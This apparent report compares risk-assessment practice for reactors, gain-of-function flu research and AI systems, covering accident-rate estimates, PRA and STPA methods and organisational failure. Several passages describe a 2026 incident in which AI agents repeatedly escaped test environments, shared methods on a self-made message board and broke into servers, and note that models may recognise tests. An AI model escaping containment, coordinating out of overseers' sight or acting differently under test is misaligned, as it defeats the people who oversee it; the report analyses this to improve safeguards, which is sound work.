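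Accidents became the bigger worry in the summer of 2014. In June the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, disclosed that some of its staff might have handled live anthrax bacteria that colleagues thought they had killed. In July it disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample without realising it contained H5N1. The same month, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a government laboratory near Washington. In a statement of 14 July, quoted in ZNetwork's *an accident waiting to happen*, the Cambridge Working Group warned that accidents with newly created "potential pandemic pathogens" raised "grave new concerns".

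In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The stated purpose was to allow time to assess the risks and benefits and develop a new policy. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and reported that it might affect 18 projects. Researchers who already had grants could choose whether to stop. Disease surveillance and vaccine development continued.

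### Two estimates from one accident record

Lipsitch and Inglesby offered an example of how to calculate the risk. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories that handled the most tightly regulated pathogens reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest grade of containment. The laboratories had operated for 2,044 laboratory-years in total, so the chance of an infection was about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. Simple models put the chance that one infection with a contagious flu virus would spread widely at 5 to 60 per cent. The chance of a pandemic is then roughly

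0.002 × 0.05 to 0.002 × 0.6 ≈ 0.0001 to 0.001

or one for every 1,000 to 10,000 years that a laboratory does such work. Records from one group of government laboratories, with three infections in 634,500 hours of work, gave a higher range of 0.05 to 0.6 per cent for each full-time worker per year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The lower figure looks like an error, because they assumed that at least 24 per cent of 7 billion people would catch the virus and at least 1 per cent of those would die, which gives about 17 million deaths.

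*Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015) used the same accident record to estimate that a virus would escape from the Rotterdam laboratory and spread onward less than once every 33 billion years. Daniel Rozell, quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, points out that this is more than twice the age of the universe.

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table shows where it comes from, for a laboratory with ten workers.

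| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, and count them per worker | 14 | The American record included no viral infections |
| Better equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination | 3 | Flu vaccines are about 65 per cent effective |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Early treatment is about 80 per cent effective |
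| Less virus shed by a vaccinated, treated worker | 100 | Assumption, with some support from clinical studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | The worker meets at most one person instead of about 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets and not to people | 2 | Assumption |

Fouchier had good reasons to expect a lower risk than average. Staff in Rotterdam handled the virus only inside airtight cabinets and had high levels of antibodies from vaccination. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, agreed that an assessment should take some account of such measures but disputed nearly every number.

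The absence of viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years proves little. It shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.15 per cent per laboratory per year (3 ÷ 2,044), which is hardly lower than the 0.2 per cent in the first estimate. Counting workers doesn't help much either, because the total number of workers included everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, however rarely they went in.

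Lipsitch and Inglesby called the tenfold reduction for better equipment "arbitrary". They thought Fouchier had partly double-counted vaccines and drugs, since many workers in the accident record already had that protection. They also estimated that vaccination and treatment would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times.

Multiplying the adjustments also assumes that they work independently, as General Electric's estimate for failed shutdowns had assumed about relays. Treatment and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. Suppose that one infection in ten goes unnoticed. The share of the original risk that remains after quarantine is then

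0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109

so quarantine divides the risk by about nine instead of 100. Even perfect quarantine of every known case could not divide it by more than ten.

A mistake can also disable other safeguards, which makes it a common-cause failure. In the CDC's accidents with anthrax and H5N1, and in a third with Ebola that December, staff removed dangerous material from a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless. The people who then handled it might have no vaccine, no airtight cabinet and no reason to report an exposure. Because of such failures, Fouchier's figure is no more believable than General Electric's.

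Lipsitch and Inglesby applied an average record to an unusual laboratory, so their range does not measure the risk in Rotterdam. They invited others to challenge and modify their numbers, and acknowledged that the virus might spread poorly among people. Fouchier relied on that possibility when he argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would be less dangerous to humans. Lipsitch and Inglesby reasonably replied that the experiments would then also be less useful for predicting which bird viruses threaten people.

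Another critic, Klotz, compared Fouchier's infection rate with one from official statistics that was 2,000 times higher (*Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, 2015). Fouchier objected that Klotz had not shown how to adjust the statistics for a laboratory's safety measures, which he called "the key challenge in this debate" (*Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, 2015).

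### The missing accident data

Nobody had the data to make that adjustment. Fouchier acknowledged that no exact figures existed for how well individual safety measures worked. Even the basic infection rate was uncertain, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at lower and higher containment levels. If only half of those years were at level 3, the infection rate there would be 0.4 per cent.

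Lipsitch and Inglesby added that many infections go unreported, partly because few laboratories routinely test their staff's blood. The American figures also left out infections that workers had caught in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, could only estimate that there were several thousand level 3 laboratories worldwide.

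There was even less evidence about whether a laboratory infection would spread. American laboratories reported 11 infections at all containment levels between 2004 and 2010, and none spread to anyone else. With so few cases, the true chance of an infection spreading could still be nearly one in four. The average would also be a poor estimate for flu, because many of the pathogens in these laboratories do not pass easily between people.

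The 1977 flu epidemic might be relevant, because the strain that reappeared that year may have come from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Fouchier argued that nobody knows what happened and that containment was much weaker at the time. Both points are fair, but excluding the epidemic removes the only plausible example of such an accident from the calculation.

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds "a clear but small risk" from laboratory accidents in the available record. That summary seems reasonable, but it does not quantify the risk for one kind of experiment. Reactor engineers had an advantage because they could count scrams and test relays. Laboratories could collect similar data by reporting every exposure, recording how many hours people work at each containment level, and measuring how often particular safeguards fail.

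### Gryphon Scientific and American policy

During the funding pause, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the research's risks and benefits. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon estimated in its 2016 report that accidents in this research in the United States had a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic each year, or once every 1,000 to 50,000 years. Gryphon's highest estimate for the whole country was about the same as Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate for a single laboratory.

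The same article extends Gryphon's estimate to the world. It doubles the risk to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of the research. The result is a worldwide risk of 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year. The last step also assumes that laboratories elsewhere are as safe as American ones, and there was little evidence for this.

These numbers are useful for comparing risks with benefits. Fouchier noted that natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, or a 3.3 per cent chance each year. At Gryphon's highest figure, and if all pandemics were equally severe, the research would have to prevent about 3 per cent of natural ones (0.1 ÷ 3.3) to make up for those it caused. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued for a harder test, which compares the research with what the same money could achieve through safer work on flu, such as better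 vaccines.

*Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017), by two of Gryphon's staff, called for more research on biosafety itself. By then the White House had issued guidance on reviewing such experiments. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause, and its parent department began to review the riskiest proposals before funding them. Reviewers had to decide whether the benefits justified the risks, but they had no numerical limit like the one that closed the issue of ejected molten fuel.

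In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials replaced the policy, which they had 120 days to do. The government had started another funding pause more than ten years after the first, despite a detailed risk assessment. An estimate with a fiftyfold range could inform the funding decision, but officials also needed agreement on how much risk was acceptable.

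### Searching for hazards in an AI system

Someone assessing a virus laboratory knows which first event to look for, but an AI system may write software, advise a chemist or run a company's accounts, and each use can go wrong in its own ways. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can list all the possible failures. They propose sampling them systematically so that assessors do not keep returning to the few dangers people usually discuss.

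Assessors examine four groups of features: an AI system's abilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its tools and access, and the parts of society or nature it could affect. They imagine one feature at a time at the highest plausible level for that system, hold the rest constant, and ask what harm becomes possible. This includes harm from things the system does well, such as breaking into a computer, and harm from its mistakes. They also look for pairs of features that are more dangerous together.

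The OpenAI break-in of July 2026 happened after this work appeared, but it shows what such a search might find. An assessor might consider an ability (persistence at difficult tasks) together with a form of access (a place where agents can leave messages), and ask what would happen if one agent found a way out of the test and told the others. The assessor would then draw an event tree starting from the escape and a fault tree for a break-in.

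The search soon becomes large, because fifty features form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore advise assessors to concentrate on known or imagined threats when combining more than two features, which brings back some of the reliance on imagination that the method was meant to reduce.

Assessors assign each chain of events one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a likelihood band. They write down their evidence and assumptions, and team members compare their reasoning if their estimates differ widely. A spreadsheet combines the results into a report card.

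Broad bands are more honest than a precise figure for something that has never happened, but the uncertainty grows along the chain. Suppose that an accident needs four steps, and assessors can say only that each has a probability between 1 and 10 per cent. The whole chain then has a probability between

0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸ and 0.1⁴ = 10⁻⁴

which is a ten-thousandfold range. Such an estimate cannot show that a system meets a strict limit. It can still show which step matters most, and the written assumptions give outsiders something definite to challenge.

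### Unsafe commands instead of broken parts

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which needs no probabilities. Rosewater and colleagues applied the same method to grid batteries. Analysts map the people and software that give commands and look for commands that could be unsafe. In an AI company, the map includes managers, monitoring programs and AI agents.

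Four questions apply to every command. The example below uses events at OpenAI in 2026, which came after Mylius's study.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example: "stop the test" |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | On-call staff let the test continue after an alert on 27 June |
| Someone gives it when it causes harm | A sudden halt might destroy evidence of what the agents were doing |
| It comes too early or too late | OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July, a week after the break-in |
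| It lasts for too long or too short a time | OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July without understanding why agents kept escaping |

A system with 24 commands produces 96 questions. A team can answer them all, which is much easier than listing everything an agent might do. Mylius also expects language models to take over part of the work, because the questions follow a fixed pattern. In an earlier trial at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that would probably have caused at least four major incidents.

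Mylius found that AI companies' safety policies described workshops and discussions with experts, but no systematic way to search for hazards. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) could fill part of that gap with few resources, but analysts can examine only the connections they have included in their diagram of the system. At OpenAI, agents created their own message board. A diagram of the system as its designers understood it would have omitted this channel, even though it was the most important one.

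### Can anyone list the failures in advance?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, raises a more basic objection. Classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes that engineers can broadly identify and describe a system's failures in advance. The method works for machinery with known parts and a limited range of operation, but Jackson and colleagues think it would need major changes to suit AI systems, because these systems have many uses and developers cannot readily inspect how they reach decisions.

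Reactor engineers could not list every pathway either, so an incomplete list alone does not distinguish AI from reactors. But an AI system can discover and exploit failures by itself, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out. Suppose one of a test environment's 1,000 settings is wrong. A fault that affects one setting at random has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting the wrong one, while an agent that tries every setting will find it. Assessors who treated the agent as a random fault would therefore put its chance of finding the error 1,000 times too low.

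The data are also weak. Test scores can show that a model has an ability, but not how often someone will use it to cause harm. Companies may not report failures, and incident records often do not show what the AI contributed. One approach estimates how much damage attackers do without AI and then adds the effect of a new model. Jackson and colleagues expect this approach to become harder as attackers adopt AI, because there will be no recent record of attacks without it.

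Most current models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Bayesian networks can represent the connections between inputs using diagrams that record how the probability of one event depends on others. But an event with ten yes-or-no causes may need 1,024 probabilities (2¹⁰), and experts would have to supply many of them by judgement.

Jackson and colleagues still want to adapt the method, and they call Wisakanto and colleagues' version robust and defensible, though this praise is not independent because Wisakanto co-wrote the Jackson paper. There is also a practical reason to continue. Developers who follow the European Union's code of practice already have to model serious risks with "state of the art" methods, but the code doesn't specify which methods qualify.

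*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares risk management in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five fields combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against the worst events. Touzet and colleagues doubt that developers can offer such guarantees for current AI models, which come from automated training rather than a blueprint. They recommend research on systems that can be proven safe.

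That research may take a long time, but some firm safeguards do not require anyone to understand the model. An agent on a computer with no physical connection to the internet cannot use the internet to break into another company's servers, whatever the agent has learned. Similarly, the American rule on failed shutdowns required separate equipment before experts had agreed how often the original equipment would fail. But isolation would not protect customers who use an agent online, and a person could still connect the computer by mistake.

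### Nineteen years and seven weeks

The NRC took 19 years to close the issue of ejected molten fuel, from its recognition in 1981 to a final decision in 2000. In November 2026 Google released its fourth AI model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At that rate a company would release more than 560 models in 19 years. Several of those might be minor variants, and few companies could keep up the pace, but a 19-year investigation of any one model would finish too late to guide decisions about it.

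Much of the reactor research would go faster with AI. Engineers had to rely on small models of a plant, whereas AI developers can test the real system and run thousands of copies at once. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that an agent leaves its test environment less than once in a million attempts. This takes 3 million attempts without an escape. If each lasts an hour and 10,000 run at the same time, the work takes

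3,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 300 hours

or less than two weeks. The result would be valid only if the attempts were independent and the agents behaved as they would in real use, which is doubtful when models can recognise a test. If agents share a message board, a million attempts may provide little more evidence than one.

Language models can also speed up searching for hazards and reading records. But people have to check the models' work, as the investigators at OpenAI found, and adding computers will not speed up that checking.

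Other delays come from outside the laboratory. OpenAI did not find or disclose some incidents from May and June until the autumn. A developer can search its records sooner, but it cannot know about harm that victims have not noticed. Outside experts also need time to disagree. The NRC took more than three years to release David Williams's critique of its work on molten fuel. An efficient regulator could have avoided most of that delay, but understanding 130 pages of technical argument would still have taken time. Governments also need time to decide how much risk the public should accept, and that decision is less legitimate if a company makes it alone to meet a release date.

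Evidence about AI also goes out of date sooner. The NRC could apply its results for years because the reactors and their containment buildings hardly changed, whereas a new AI model may have abilities that the old tests did not cover. Developers could reduce this problem by studying safeguards that change more slowly, such as the isolation of the test environment and the rules for stopping a test. They could reuse that evidence for several models, provided they checked that a more capable model could not defeat the same safeguards. If they cannot check something in time, they can delay the release or restrict what the model can access.

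### Lessons from organisations that failed

Some researchers think the most useful precedents concern how organisations behave more than how to calculate risk. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that people knew beforehand about the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, but that social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. Accidents can also happen when every component meets its specification, so a model's good test scores do not show that the system around it is safe.

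In several of the cases, people had some warning before the accident. Denbury's staff knew that the ground moved along the Satartia pipeline, and OpenAI received an alert two weeks before the break-in. Other dangers were harder to foresee. Nobody had predicted that fuel in reactors would bend, and the danger of mirror bacteria became clear only when experts in several fields combined their knowledge. Kroll and colleagues object to discussing disasters from hypothetical future AI because they say it distracts from systems already in use. A rule against discussing hypothetical dangers would have prevented biologists from considering mirror bacteria while they could still decide not to make them.

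*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals on the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

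Barkett and colleagues identify four causes: pressure to produce, confidence from past success, poor communication between parts of an organisation, and regulators who lose their independence. They find all four in AI companies and cite the Hugging Face break-in as a warning. Poor communication is the clearest of the four in that case, because the leaders who restarted OpenAI's tests did not know about the message board their own responders had found. It is harder to show that past success made them careless.

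The historical evidence is also selective, because Barkett and colleagues chose three organisations that had suffered disasters. Others may have worked under the same pressures without one. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how such drift happens but not how often it ends badly, and that AI companies discuss their own risks more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage.

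They propose testing their argument by checking whether changes to companies' safety policies follow new evidence about risk, which would suggest learning, or competitors' releases, which would suggest slipping standards. Researchers could do this now from published policies, without waiting for a disaster. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to have the authority to stop a release without permission from managers under pressure to ship it. That authority would have been relevant on 27 June, although the on-call staff would also have needed to recognise the danger.

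### Is the nuclear comparison any use?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that a nuclear weapon has one narrow purpose, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead AI development, software is hard to detect, and experts disagree more about its dangers.

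Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when two technologies differ. It can supply concepts, warn against policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. This argument is a good reason to study the history, but it gives only weak support for copying a particular institution, because that requires the two cases to be similar in the ways that matter.

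Many of the critics' points concern weapons and treaties. They apply less to a comparison with reactor safety, where private companies also built the machines and experts also disagreed. AI's wide range of uses remains a difference, because a reactor does one job in one place.

The Reactor Safety Study may seem a poor precedent. It examined two reactors, neither made by the company that supplied Three Mile Island's, and the accident there might have been bad luck. On this view, the study is just one of many examples of people underestimating a risk, and is little help in deciding what to do with AI.

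The objection is right about the numbers, and the study's figures are not a sound basis for predicting accidents with AI. But the lesson about operators who turn down a working safeguard does not depend on how often reactors melt down. An AI developer can similarly overlook human error by asking only whether an alert will sound, and not what staff will do when they hear it.

### The seven cases compared

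The table compares the cases on the factors that most affected how they were managed. "Reversible" means people could stop the harm from spreading after a first accident, though they could not undo deaths or injuries.

| Case | How people recognised it | Interim measure | Testable? | Reversible? | Who could enforce a halt | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core meltdown | Expert review of two planned reactors, 1966 | Better emergency cooling, then temperature limits | Yes, in a small reactor | Partly, as contamination can last for decades | Nuclear regulator | Cooling rule in 1973, with limits that later fuels called into question |
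| Ejected molten fuel | Risk assessment of one plant, 1981 | None required | Yes, in scale models | Partly, as above | Nuclear regulator | Numerical limit, 2000 |
| Carbon dioxide pipelines | Company and regulator's analysis, then a rupture in 2020 | Guidance in Britain, a reminder to operators in the United States | Yes, with trial releases | Yes, once the gas disperses | Pipeline regulators | British rules in 2026, American rules still pending |
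| Grid batteries | Explosion in 2019, though specialists knew about the gas | Voluntary advice for older plants | Yes, from one cell to a whole installation | Yes, once the fire and gas are gone | Authorities that adopt fire codes | New standards, with older plants unresolved |
| Recombinant DNA | A colleague's objection, 1971 | Voluntary moratorium, then containment | Yes, in contained laboratories and animals | Uncertain at the time | Nobody at first, later the NIH for work it funded | Gradual relaxation from 1978 |
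| Mirror bacteria | Analysis across several fields, published in 2024 | Voluntary pause and refusals by funders | Only in part, without making one | Probably not | Funders for their own grants, nobody worldwide | Open, with no agreed standard of evidence |
| AI agents | Alerts, then a break-in during a test, 2026 | Company's own suspension of tests and training | Yes, but models may recognise a test | Partly, as companies can rebuild servers but not recall copied data | The developer during testing, some governments after release | Open |
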